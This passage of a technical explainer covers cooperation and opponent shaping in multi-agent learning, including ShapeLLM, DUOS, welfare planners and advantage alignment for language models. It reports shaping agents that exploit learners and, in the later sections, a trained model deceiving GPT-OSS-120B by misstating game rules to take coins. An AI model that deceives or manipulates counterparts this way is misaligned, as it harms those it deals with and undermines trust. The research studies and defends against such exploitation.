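Exploitability matters less when one developer controls every agent and no outsider can join, and 49.9 each is close to the best possible result in that setting. For agents that will meet other organisations' systems, exploitability matters a great deal, because the behaviour of their cooperative training partners is no guide to how those systems will behave.

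### Which agent earned the reward?

The second drawback remains even when all agents share their payoffs. An agent that sees only the group's total payoff cannot tell how much of it came from its own actions, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

The n-player version of the running example shows how this grows with the group. Suppose everyone cooperates at random half the time. If one player switches from defecting to cooperating, the total rises by 2. But every other player's choice also moves the total by 2, and together these choices add random variation with a standard deviation of √(n − 1), which is 1 with two players, 3 with ten and 10 with 101. To detect the effect of its own choice, a learner must therefore average over a number of games that grows in proportion to n − 1.

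Cooperating lowers a selfish learner's reward by 1 in a group of any size, while the variation caused by the other agents is 1.5/√(n − 1), which shrinks as the group grows. Selfish learners therefore get a clearer signal to defect in larger groups, while the signal to cooperate becomes fainter for summed-reward learners.

The same weakness lets agents free ride even without selfish aims. An idle agent gets the same reward as the agents doing the work, and if they are already doing well, training gives it little information about what it could add. Researchers call such agents "lazy agents".

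In 2025, Willis and colleagues trained new groups for Commons Harvest and Clean Up, starting from policies that had learned the game alone. Fully selfish groups failed to cooperate. Groups trained at the estimated self-interest level and groups trained on the full team reward both succeeded, but the former did best in both games. The researchers suggest that keeping more of one's own reward makes credit assignment easier and discourages laziness.

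They did not test that explanation directly, and the differences are small. In the staged training for Clean Up, the average total was 4,613 at s = 0.25 and 4,313 at s = 0.18, the setting closer to the full team reward. With five runs at each setting, that gap was not statistically significant.

The arithmetic supports only part of their explanation. In the ten-player example, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.4 halves the noise from the other players, from 3 to 1.5. This helps an agent learn skills that pay off for itself, such as finding and picking apples. But the lower weight also cuts the gain from cooperating from 2 to 0.2, which makes it harder for the agent to learn that cooperation is worthwhile. A weight just above the threshold should help most when individual skill is the hard part of the game.

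Commons Harvest also shows that learners can perform poorly even when their incentives agree. Seven agents that effectively shared a team reward harvested less in total than one agent playing alone. All seven would have been better off if one had used the solo policy while the other six stayed in an empty corner. Willis and colleagues attribute this to how difficult it is to coordinate independent learners.

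Several remedies reduce the problem. The staged training just described helps because agents learn the environment before they have to deal with many other agents. Targeted transfers should help too, because when an agent receives a share from only one neighbour, only that neighbour's reward adds noise. An older idea, the difference reward, gives an agent the group's total minus what the total would have been if the agent had taken some default action. In the running example, with defection as the default, a cooperator receives exactly 2 and the noise disappears. However, this method requires knowing or estimating what would have happened under the default action.

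Piche and colleagues remove a different source of noise, the luck of the deal. They play several complete games from the same random seed, so that the players get the same hands in each, and compare the return in one game with the average of the others. Variation in what the players do remains. They used this technique for their summed-reward agents, and when they removed it from advantage alignment training in Trust-and-Split, learning stalled. All their games have two players, so we can learn little from the results about large groups.

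### When one prosocial player is enough

A designer often controls only one agent in a group. In the prisoner's dilemma, making that agent prosocial mostly benefits whoever exploits it, but in some other games it can improve the agent's own results. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave an early demonstration of this improvement in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*.

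In a Stag Hunt, each player either hunts a stag, which takes two players, or forages for mushrooms, which is safe. The table below shows the row player's payoffs, which are from their experiments except for the penalty for hunting alone. They varied that penalty, and it is set at −2 here.

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2 | −2 |
| Forage | 1 | 1 |

Hunting together is best for both players, and neither would leave a joint hunt, but doubt can keep them from starting one. A selfish player who thinks the other will hunt with probability p expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting, which exceeds the guaranteed 1 from foraging only if p is above three quarters. Two players who start with less confidence than that will forage, see each other forage and become even less confident.

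A player who gives equal weight to both rewards also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone. This lowers its threshold for hunting to three eighths, half the selfish player's threshold. If both players start at p = 0.5, the prosocial player hunts. The selfish partner sees this, grows more confident and may begin to hunt as well, because hunting with a hunter already gives it a higher reward. This can fail because the prosocial player also loses confidence each time it hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the range of starting beliefs leading to a joint hunt widens as either player becomes more prosocial. In their experiments with policy gradient learners, one prosocial player was almost as effective as two.

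They advise against giving the other's reward more weight than one's own. If the other's reward has equal or less weight, an agent accepts a loss only when the sum of the two payoffs rises. If it has more, the agent may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain.

Making one player prosocial was not always enough in groups of five. It had a large effect when that player was at the center and the other four were connected only to it, but when everyone was connected to everyone, even several prosocial players sometimes made no difference. The same happened in a "weak-link" game, where each player's effort lowers its own payoff but the group's result depends on whoever puts in the least. A prosocial player there cannot raise the result while another player puts in less effort.

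The two-player result depends on cooperation being the selfish partner's best response to a cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner does better by defecting against a committed cooperator, so the prosocial player's example gives it no reason to cooperate. Only reciprocity, as in tit-for-tat, would give it a reason, but an agent trained on the summed reward has no incentive to learn to reciprocate as long as it treats its partner's behaviour as fixed.

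## Giving the shaping agent a welfare objective

A shaping agent trained on the summed reward can still have a reason to reciprocate, because its training also covers what the partner does after learning. A designer could therefore leave the partner selfish and put the prosocial term only in the shaper's objective. The shaper would then benefit from teaching the partner to cooperate, and would not have a self-interested shaper's reason to extort it.

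### ShapeLLM with two payoff tables

Garcia Segura and colleagues tried something close to this with their method, ShapeLLM. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model trained to follow instructions. In each round, each copy is given the payoffs and a record of past moves, and replies with a single token, such as C or D. Any other reply is penalized. PPO updates the learner after every 20-round episode but the shaper only after a trial of five episodes, so the shaper's total reward includes rounds played after the learner has been updated.

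With the ordinary payoffs of the running example, the shaper ended up earning 3.96 a round and the learner 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly. It earned more than it could have through extortion, which can yield at most about 3.67 in this game before the learner loses its reason to cooperate.

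The researchers then raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and changed no other payoff for either player. They suggest thinking of the extra points as an intrinsic reward for reaching the best overall outcome. All five runs ended in mutual cooperation. The shaper averaged 5.88 and the learner 2.86, which implies that both cooperated in about 95% of rounds. In ordinary points, the shaper earned about 3.0, nearly one less than when it exploited the learner, while the learner earned almost three more.

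They also tested a Stag Hunt in which players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, and the average across all pairs was 1.30. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96. This shaper had no prosocial term and didn't need one, because the best outcome for it was also the best for the learner. A longer horizon was enough to get the pair past the initial risk of hunting stag alone.

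There is less evidence for cooperative shaping than for exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the prompts and the learner's starting behaviour only in the exploitative experiments, where the shaper still came out ahead. They also tuned some of the shaper's training settings separately for each game. All the results come from one small model choosing between two moves, with no chance to negotiate in words.

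### How a summed reward weakens the threat

The shaper's reward of 6 for mutual cooperation equals the sum of the two agents' payoffs (3 + 3). Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum in every outcome. They report in a footnote, without training scores, that this shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. The table shows the shaper's reward under each version.

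| Outcome | Ordinary payoffs | Modified payoffs | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the learner cooperates | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the shaper cooperates | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The modified payoffs and the summed reward differ only when the learner defects. The footnote doesn't include an analysis of the difference, but one possible explanation is that a selfish learner cooperates only if defecting has consequences, and the summed reward removes the shaper's immediate reason to impose them. Under the summed reward, the shaper loses 2 points by punishing a defector, just as an ordinary learner would. Under the modified payoffs, it gains 1 point, so it still has a reason to defect in return.

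That explains the equilibrium of a single round, but a shaper trains over many of the learner's updates. The next table uses the small model from the first section to show what happens over a longer period. In it, A plays each policy for four episodes against a naive learner that starts by cooperating half the time. The extorting policy is the earlier one that returns cooperation with probability 0.6.

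| A's policy | Own reward | Modified payoffs | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Extort | 11.1 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10.8 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Always cooperate | 2.7 | 5.4 | 17.8 |

Tit-for-tat is the best of the four strategies under both prosocial objectives. Once the learner cooperates fully, tit-for-tat earns the summed-reward shaper 6 a round, compared with 4 for cooperating with a permanent defector. A shaper rewarded with the sum could therefore still gain if it learned to reciprocate.

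Training is less likely to find it, though. Always cooperating earns 17.8 of a possible 21.6 under the summed reward, so the shaper loses fairly little by sticking with that strategy. Each cooperative move also adds 2 to the immediate reward, whatever the learner does. A method that gives the current episode too much weight, as Meulemans and colleagues say Lu's does, would therefore push the shaper toward cooperating unconditionally.

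Under the modified payoffs, cooperation gives the shaper the higher immediate reward only while the learner cooperates more than a third of the time. If the shaper always cooperates, the learner falls below that rate by the third episode of the small model. From then on, defection gives the shaper the higher immediate reward, which can push training away from the failing policy.

Reducing the weight on the learner's payoff doesn't solve the problem. As with ordinary learners, a weight above one third favours cooperation and a lower weight favours defection, whatever the other player does. So any weight large enough to stop the shaper from extorting also removes its immediate reason to punish.

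A bonus b paid only for mutual cooperation avoids the conflict. If the learner cooperates in every round and the shaper returns that cooperation at rate c, the shaper receives 4 − c + bc, so any bonus above 1 makes it best to return cooperation in full. Defecting against a defector still earns 1 instead of 0. Garcia Segura and colleagues' bonus of 3 exceeded this threshold. However, the designer has to know in advance which joint outcome deserves the bonus. That is easy with four possible outcomes but hard in games like apple harvesting, where good joint behaviour can take many forms.

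*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argued that altruism can leave every member of a family worse off. Altruists are often exploitable, and they may struggle to enforce agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayals. In the running example, two players who each put a weight above one third on the other's payoff don't need threats, since both already prefer to cooperate. The difficulty arises when one player cares that much and the other is selfish, and giving the shaper a welfare objective creates this pairing.

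Changing who moves first doesn't help either. In *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, Dijkstra (2007) found that, in general, an altruist who moves first against several selfish agents can get the outcome she wants only if each selfish agent's action has no marginal effect on anyone else's payoff. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because cooperating gives the other player 3 points. If a summed-reward shaper commits to cooperating, the learner defects and the total is 4. If the learner moves first, it knows the shaper will cooperate either way, so it defects and the total is again 4. To reach 6, the shaper must commit to a response rule, such as tit-for-tat, and follow it even when punishing lowers the total for that round.

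### Using the shared objective only with some partners

A designer could also reserve the welfare objective for partners that are trained on it too. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with DUOS, which trains a network to act as an agent's learning rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own experience to update its policy. During training, DUOS played copies of itself 40% of the time and naive learners another 40%, with the rest split between partners that nearly always cooperated and partners that nearly always defected. Each agent was credited with the average of the two returns (half the summed reward) when it played a copy, and with only its own return otherwise.

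The resulting behaviour followed the same division. After 50 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners were cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then reran these matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner cooperated 14.1% of the time, so its earlier cooperation came from the changes in DUOS's policy over the matches, not from the final policy alone. Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

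The researchers gave the copies a shared objective, so self-interest does not explain their cooperation. DUOS could still retaliate and exploit after training on the average reward, probably because the same rule also had to earn its own reward against defectors and naive learners. This arrangement protects the agent but does not help the naive learner. The researchers did not report what happens when the shared objective includes naive learners.

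### A planner that can pay and fine

The threat disappears under a summed reward because the shaper can punish only by defecting, which lowers the total it is trying to raise. An outside planner that can punish in other ways doesn't have this problem. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planner that watches two selfish learners and gives each extra rewards or fines of up to 3 points. The planner's objective is the total of the learners' original payoffs. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the running example.

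The planner looks one update ahead, as LOLA does. Write V for the learners' total payoff, Vᵢ* for learner i's payoff including the planner's rewards and fines, and ηᵢ for its step size. The planner changes its own parameters in the direction

Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢ*)ᵀ ∇ᵢV,

where the subscript p marks the planner's parameters and i those of learner i. Each term multiplies how far the planner can turn a learner's next update by how much the total would gain from a change in that learner's behaviour. This is LOLA's shaping term with the group's total in place of the agent's own reward. LOLA's ordinary gradient drops out, because the planner affects the total only through what the learners learn.

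The learners played single rounds and started with a 25% chance of cooperating. The table shows the chance that both cooperated after 4,000 rounds, first without a planner and then with one. The last column shows this chance after another 4,000 rounds with the planner switched off.

| Game | No planner | Planner active | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
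| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once most moves were cooperative, fining the few defections cost less than rewarding cooperation, so it stopped giving rewards and the amount it handed out fell toward zero. Apart from a small cost term, its objective didn't count fines as a loss of welfare, so a planner maximizing total welfare could still threaten the learners with them. This accounting omits a real loss if the fines matter to the learners who pay them.

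After the planner was switched off, cooperation survived in the Stag Hunt because neither learner could gain by defecting alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners went back to defecting once they had time to relearn. The learners in the ShapeLLM experiment would presumably also go back to defecting with a new partner that didn't reciprocate, though Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this.

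The method also depends on accurate information about payoffs. When Baumann and colleagues made the planner estimate payoffs from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average reward or fine rose from 0.77 to 3.31 a round. Restricting the planner to moving points between the learners reduced mutual cooperation less, to 91.4%.

### The Good Shepherd and human players

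The planner just described looks only one update ahead. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a steering agent, which they call a mechanism, to look much further ahead. Training uses two loops. In the inner loop, the mechanism keeps its policy fixed while "participants" repeatedly play against it and improve their own rewards by gradient ascent. In the outer loop, the mechanism changes its policy to raise its total return over the participants' whole course of learning. The participants then start again from random policies.

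The method has two versions. One calculates the mechanism's gradient through every step of the participants' learning, so it needs access to their inner workings. The other makes small random changes to the mechanism's policy, runs the inner loop for each, and shifts the policy toward the changes that did best.

They first tried both versions in twelve two-player games, where the mechanism maximised its own return. It matched the best of several standard strategies in eleven games and clearly beat them in the prisoner's dilemma. These results show successful steering but provide little evidence about welfare.

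The group objective appears in a separate resource-sharing game. Four participants each receive an endowment and choose what fraction to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6, and the mechanism chooses how to divide it among the participants. Each participant tries to maximise its own earnings, while the mechanism tries to maximise the average earnings of all four. If the mechanism divided the pool equally, a participant would get back only 0.4 for every 1 it contributed, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

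The trained mechanism produced higher average welfare than four fixed rules, including equal division and division in proportion to each contribution. The proportional rule returns 1.6 for every 1 contributed, so it gives everyone a reason to contribute everything. But the participants had only ten learning steps. At the researchers' learning rate, a participant with an endowment of 0.3 would raise its contribution by only 18 percentage points in that time. The trained mechanism's advantage over this rule probably came from making the participants learn faster, and a longer game might have erased it.

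Balaguer and colleagues then replaced the artificial participants with people. They recruited 236 groups of four through crowdsourcing platforms and paid them a bonus based on their game earnings. Each group played ten rounds with equal division, then two other mechanisms in varying order. The trained mechanism kept its advantage over the fixed rules, which suggests that steering learned entirely in simulation can carry over to human players.

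But the test has weaknesses. When people dropped out, random moves replaced theirs. These moves made up 39% of all responses, and the researchers later removed them from the analysis. That could not undo their effect on the people who stayed, who had shared a pool with random players. The researchers plotted the average returns with standard errors but gave no figures for the size of the advantage in the text.

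### Who chooses the objective

In each of these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a good result without input from the learners. Their choices were not neutral, because a sum or an average ignores how the payoffs are divided. In the running example, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner count as much as 2 each. In the resource game, the mechanism always distributes the whole pool, so the division has no direct effect on its objective, and it can use the division purely as an incentive, favouring whichever participants respond best. A sum also needs a common unit. If a designer doubles the numbers used to record one learner's payoffs, the shaper will give that learner twice the weight even though nothing has changed for the learner.

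Balaguer and colleagues treat this kind of steering as a normal task of institutions, which already use taxes and exemptions to encourage behaviour such as charitable giving. Baumann and colleagues make a similar comparison with the police and the courts. On this view, a shaper that reciprocates changes what cooperation is worth, and the learner responds to a real incentive. In the ShapeLLM experiment, the learner's own payoff was 2.86 instead of 1.

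The opposing view is that steering a learner can be objectionable even when it is beneficial, because the learner did not agree to it and had no information about what the shaper was trying to do. Garcia Segura and colleagues call it manipulation when a shaper steers others' learning for its own advantage, but they present the same technique as a way to reach mutually beneficial outcomes "regardless of the goals of their opponents". Someone who objects to manipulation may find that phrase worrying. Baumann and colleagues recommend that learning agents make their intentions as transparent as possible, which would help a planner steer them but would not reveal the planner's intentions to them.

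One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the learner would behave the same way if it had full information about the shaper's policy. A learner facing tit-for-tat would, because cooperating is its best reply. The learner that earned 0.10 would not, because it could have earned at least 1 by defecting. Its partner profited because the learner had not found this better reply, which is manipulation in a sense that the cooperative version largely avoids.

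This test detects deception but not unfair terms. A fully informed learner would still cooperate with an extorter, because 1.8 is better than 1. The test also misses cases where a shaper removes the alternatives, as SHAPER did when it collected the "defect" coins before its partner could reach them. When the learners are people, a payoff measures only part of what they care about. A bonus in an online experiment is a reasonable stand-in for a participant's interests during that experiment, but an institution that steers people for years using a similar measure could raise their scores while working against things they value more.

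## Advantage alignment: keeping one's own reward and changing the update

A shaping agent trained on the summed reward loses points whenever it punishes a defector, which makes it easy to exploit. Advantage alignment avoids this by keeping the agent's own reward and changing only the update. The update weights the partner's advantage positively when the agent has recently done well and negatively when the agent has recently done badly. Duque and colleagues derived this weighting from two assumptions about the partner.

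### From two assumptions to a formula

Advantage alignment assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own return. It also assumes that the partner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ₂), where Q₂ is the return the partner expects from the action and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. At β = 0 the partner chooses at random, and at high β it nearly always takes the best action.

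An agent can influence such a partner by changing what the partner's actions are worth. Call the agent player 1 and the partner player 2, and write aₜ and bₜ for their actions in round t. A₁(t) and A₂(t) are their advantages in that round, now calculated for the pair of actions the two players took. If the partner's policy π₂ depends on the agent's parameters, the agent's policy gradient has two parts:

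∇V₁ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A₁(t) ( ∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ) ) ].

All derivatives are with respect to the agent's own parameters. A naive learner keeps only the first part. The second part favours partner actions that turn out well for the agent, and four steps turn it into a form the agent can compute.

1. Under the second assumption, log π₂ = βQ₂ − log Z, where Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Z does not depend on which action the partner takes, and the agent's advantages average zero in every situation, so Z drops out. This leaves β E[ Σₜ γᵗ A₁(t) ∇Q₂(sₜ, bₜ) ].
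2. Q₂ is the partner's immediate reward plus γ times V₂, the return it expects from the next situation. The agent affects V₂ through its later actions. Duque and colleagues leave out the effect of the agent's action in the same round. In the running example this makes no difference, because the agent's cooperation gives the partner 3 whichever action the partner takes.
3. The policy gradient formula works for V₂ as well. The gradient ∇V₂ adds up ∇ log π₁ over the agent's later actions, each multiplied by the partner's advantage A₂ in that round.
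4. Every later action of the agent now carries a product of two advantages, the agent's own from an earlier round and the partner's from the current one. Grouping the terms by the agent's action gives a modified advantage, which replaces the ordinary one in the update.

The result is

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ S(t) A₂(t), where S(t) = γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …

S(t) is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. Intuitively, if the partner's earlier action turned out well for the agent, benefiting the partner now makes that action more rewarding for the partner, so the partner learns to repeat it.

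The exact discounts are partly a design choice. Multiplying out the four steps gives every past advantage the same weight, whereas the published formula gives older ones less weight. In the code for their basic version, Duque and colleagues add up the past advantages without discounting and divide by the number of rounds, because this worked better. They also tune β rather than measuring it from the partner's behaviour.

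The formula needs no derivatives through the partner's learning, so it fits into standard methods such as PPO by swapping one advantage for another.

### A weight that follows recent experience

The added term has four cases, depending on the signs of the two advantages. Their names come from an experiment in which Duque and colleagues switched off each case separately.

| Agent's recent advantages | Action's advantage for the partner | Effect of the added term on the action | Name |
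|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More probable | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Less probable | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less probable | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More probable | Spiteful |

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and cooperating has an advantage of −0.2 for the agent and +1 for the partner. If the agent's only past advantage was +1, one round ago, then S is 0.9 and

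A* = −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.61,

so the update favours cooperating. If the past advantage was −1, A* is −0.2 − 0.81 = −1.01 and the update discourages it. Simply adding the two advantages, as training on the summed reward does, gives 0.8 whatever happened before.

We can therefore think of βγS as a prosocial weight w that changes with the agent's experience. In the running example, cooperation is worthwhile when w is above one third. Suppose both players cooperate half the time and ignore the past, so each expects a reward of 2 per round. The next table shows the weight in the second round for the same β and γ.

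| First round | Agent's payoff | Agent's past advantage | Weight w | A* for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | +1 | 0.81 | +0.7 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0 | −2 | −1.62 | −2.9 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | +2 | 1.62 | +1.9 |
| Both defected | 1 | −1 | −0.81 | −1.7 |

The update favours cooperation after the partner has cooperated and defection after the partner has defected, which is tit-for-tat. It favours cooperation even after the agent has exploited the partner, because exploiting the partner earns the agent 4, its best possible payoff. If β were below about 0.41, the update would not favour cooperation after mutual cooperation, because the immediate gain from defecting would outweigh the added term.

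An advantage, though, measures how much better or worse an agent does than it expected. An agent that has come to expect exploitation has past advantages close to zero, so w is close to zero too, and the added term gives it little push to retaliate.

### How the method relates to LOLA and LOQA

Duque and colleagues argue that earlier shaping methods already multiply advantages in this way. One such method, LOLA, differentiates through the partner's next update. Their first theorem is that LOLA's update contains products of the two players' advantages, assuming that training can adjust the probability of each action in each situation independently. Here β is the partner's step size.

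The published proof has a flaw. It multiplies ∇₁∇₂V₁ by ∇₂V₂, which treats the partner's next step as fixed, whereas LOLA's shaping term multiplies ∇₁∇₂V₂ by ∇₂V₁. Repeating the calculation with LOLA's term still gives products of advantages, including the agent's earlier advantages multiplied by the partner's later ones, so the two methods are related even though the theorem's formula differs from LOLA's.

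The second theorem concerns LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness), an earlier method from several of the same researchers that also assumes the partner favours actions with higher Q-values. LOQA's shaping term has the same form as the one above, except that it multiplies each past advantage by one minus the estimated probability of the partner's action in that round, so unlikely partner actions count for more. That probability is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the size of a bid. Advantage alignment omits this factor, so it can handle continuous actions.

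### Mutual defection is still a resting point

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. By the third theorem, advantage alignment preserves Nash equilibria, so players already in one will stay there. This is because all the actions a player uses in equilibrium must be equally good for it, so its advantages are zero, and so is any product that contains them.

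This works when each player always takes the same action in a given situation. It can fail when players randomise, because the proof averages each player's advantage over the other's actions, while the update uses the advantage for the actual pair of actions. Consider a game of Chicken that gives 3 each for mutual cooperation, 4 to a lone defector and 1 to its partner, and 0 each for mutual defection. If both players cooperate half the time, either action earns 2 on average, so this is an equilibrium. But after a round of mutual cooperation, the agent's past advantage is +1, and cooperating again gives the partner 1.5 more than its expected reward. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, A* for cooperating is about +1.2, and the update moves the agent away from the equilibrium.

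The theorem also holds for permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which is a weakness. Two agents that always defect get exactly what they expect, so all their advantages are zero and neither learns anything. The theorem guarantees that agents will stay in an equilibrium once they reach it, whether it is cooperative or bad.

Agents that still cooperate occasionally can escape mutual defection, but it is difficult. Suppose both cooperate in 1% of rounds. After a round in which only the partner cooperated, A* for returning the cooperation is about +6, a very strong signal. But the agent gets this signal only if the partner cooperates in one round and the agent cooperates in the next, which happens about once in 10,000 times. After mutual defection, by far the most common outcome, A* for cooperating is about −1. Whether the agents escape therefore depends on their starting policies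 and how much they explore. Duque and colleagues add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, which should help.

### Results with small networks

Duque and colleagues first trained agents on a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents used recurrent networks that took the whole history as input, and they learned policies close to tit-for-tat across ten random seeds.

The researchers also paired their trained agents with agents from several other methods in the Coin Game, using ten seeds of each. In this game, a player earns 1 for taking any coin, and the other player loses 3 if the coin is their colour. The researchers' agents did about as well as LOQA's.

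The negotiation game tested continuous actions. Two players each bid between 0 and 5 for every item, which is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. A player who bids p against the other's q receives p/max(5, p + q) of the item's value to them. With two items that the players value in opposite ways, each player earns 3 if both bid 5 on everything, and 5 if each bids 5 on the item they value more and 0 on the other.

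Selfish PPO agents learned to bid high on everything. Advantage alignment agents bid high at first but gradually learned to cooperate with each other, and an opponent that always bid 5 did not exploit them. Training was unstable, so the researchers could not use the final policies and instead chose the saved version with the best return during training, which shows that training can find a good policy in this game but not that it converges to one.

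The largest test was Commons Harvest, the seven-agent apple game, in a version where each agent sees only the pixels around it. The score was the average return of five trained copies playing alongside two exploiters, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and a selfish baseline trained for a billion steps gets 1. Advantage alignment scored 1.78 and 1.48 in the two scenarios, an average of 1.63, and no other method tested averaged above 0.94. The researchers picked the best of ten seeds and evaluated it 100 times, following the rules of an earlier contest, so the score is weak evidence of how a typical training run performs.

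The winning policy, trained with β = 1, was also less friendly than one might expect from its score. Each agent guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached it and picked its apples with moderate restraint. At β = 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At β = 2, most produced agents that moved along fixed paths and left some apples on every bush. These agents earned the highest total return when they played with each other, but they did poorly in the evaluation, where greedy outsiders exploited them. Tuning β for the evaluation score therefore selected the agents that were best at keeping others out.

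The formula for larger groups may contribute to this. It multiplies the agent's own past advantages by the sum of everyone else's current advantages:

Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Sᵢ(t) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aⱼ(t).

If one player harms the agent, the weight on all the other players falls, including those who were not involved. Harming an innocent player then counts as much as harming the culprit. This problem cannot arise in a two-player game.

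### Training language models

The compute LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage alignment needs little more compute than ordinary training. Piche and colleagues adapted it to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model they also used for their summed-reward agents.

They calculate A* once for each turn of a conversation and apply it to every token the model wrote in that turn. They estimate advantages with the same-seed comparison described earlier. In half of the training games, the agent plays against an earlier version of itself, drawn from a buffer. This is meant to prevent it from learning a policy that works only against its latest self.

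The researchers used three ten-round games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 5 for a lone defector. They relabelled the actions A and B so that the model would not recognise the game. The second, Split No-Comm, resembles the negotiation game above, with publicly known values of 1 or 10 for hats, books and balls. The third was Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game from their summed-reward experiments.

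Ordinary selfish training made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games, although some had started out fairly cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Advantage alignment did much better. The table gives average rewards per round over eight seeds. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are models trained on the summed reward, and the defectors are models trained on their own reward.

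| Game | Partner | Advantage alignment agent | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm | Cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Split No-Comm | Defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trust-and-Split | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Two defectors earn 82.5 each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, so the agents lost very little by not defecting from the start. An unconditional cooperator in Split No-Comm earned only 68.3 against a defector, which earned 141.7. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with cooperators, and lost only the first round to a defector.

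They were less considerate toward cooperators, as we should expect from agents that keep their own reward. In Split No-Comm, copies of the agent got about 86% of the best possible total, which implies that two perfect cooperators would earn about 128 each. A cooperator paired with the agent earned 102.7, about a fifth less than that.

Piche and colleagues tested whether a prompt could do the same job as training by giving the untrained model tit-for-tat instructions. The model followed them well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not reach robust cooperation in the other two games.

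### Learners trained against the finished agent

A harder test is to freeze an agent and train another model to earn as much as it can against it. Piche and colleagues first did this to two 2025 models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, both set to low reasoning effort. In Trust-and-Split, a small Qwen model learned to exploit each of them. It sometimes misstated the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and should take them, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Exploitation began after about 50 training steps against GPT-OSS-120B and about 150 against GPT-5 nano, although the GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run.

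The researchers then trained learners against the frozen advantage alignment agents, again using eight seeds. The learners could not exploit these agents and ended up cooperating, since cooperation was the most profitable response.

This is good evidence that the agents resist an ordinary selfish learner, but weaker evidence about other attackers. The learners all used the same policy gradient method, and LOLA also resisted an attacker trained that way before evolutionary search found one that beat it. The agents were also frozen, so the test measures how their fixed policies influence a learner, not whether an attacker could steer them while they were still learning.

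### What each part of the training contributes

Piche and colleagues removed the main components in turn. The table gives average self-play rewards over three seeds.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of earlier agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
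| No advantage alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The advantage alignment term is the only component necessary in all three games. Without it, every run became greedy, even with the buffer. The buffer matters in Split No-Comm, and the seed comparison in Trust-and-Split.

β has to be neither too small nor too large. With a small value, training resembles ordinary selfish learning. With a large one, Piche and colleagues saw agents increase the added term by making their own advantages negative. A product of two negative numbers is positive, so the update can then favour outcomes that are bad for both players, as in the spiteful case above. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the game.

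### What the method requires, and where it failed

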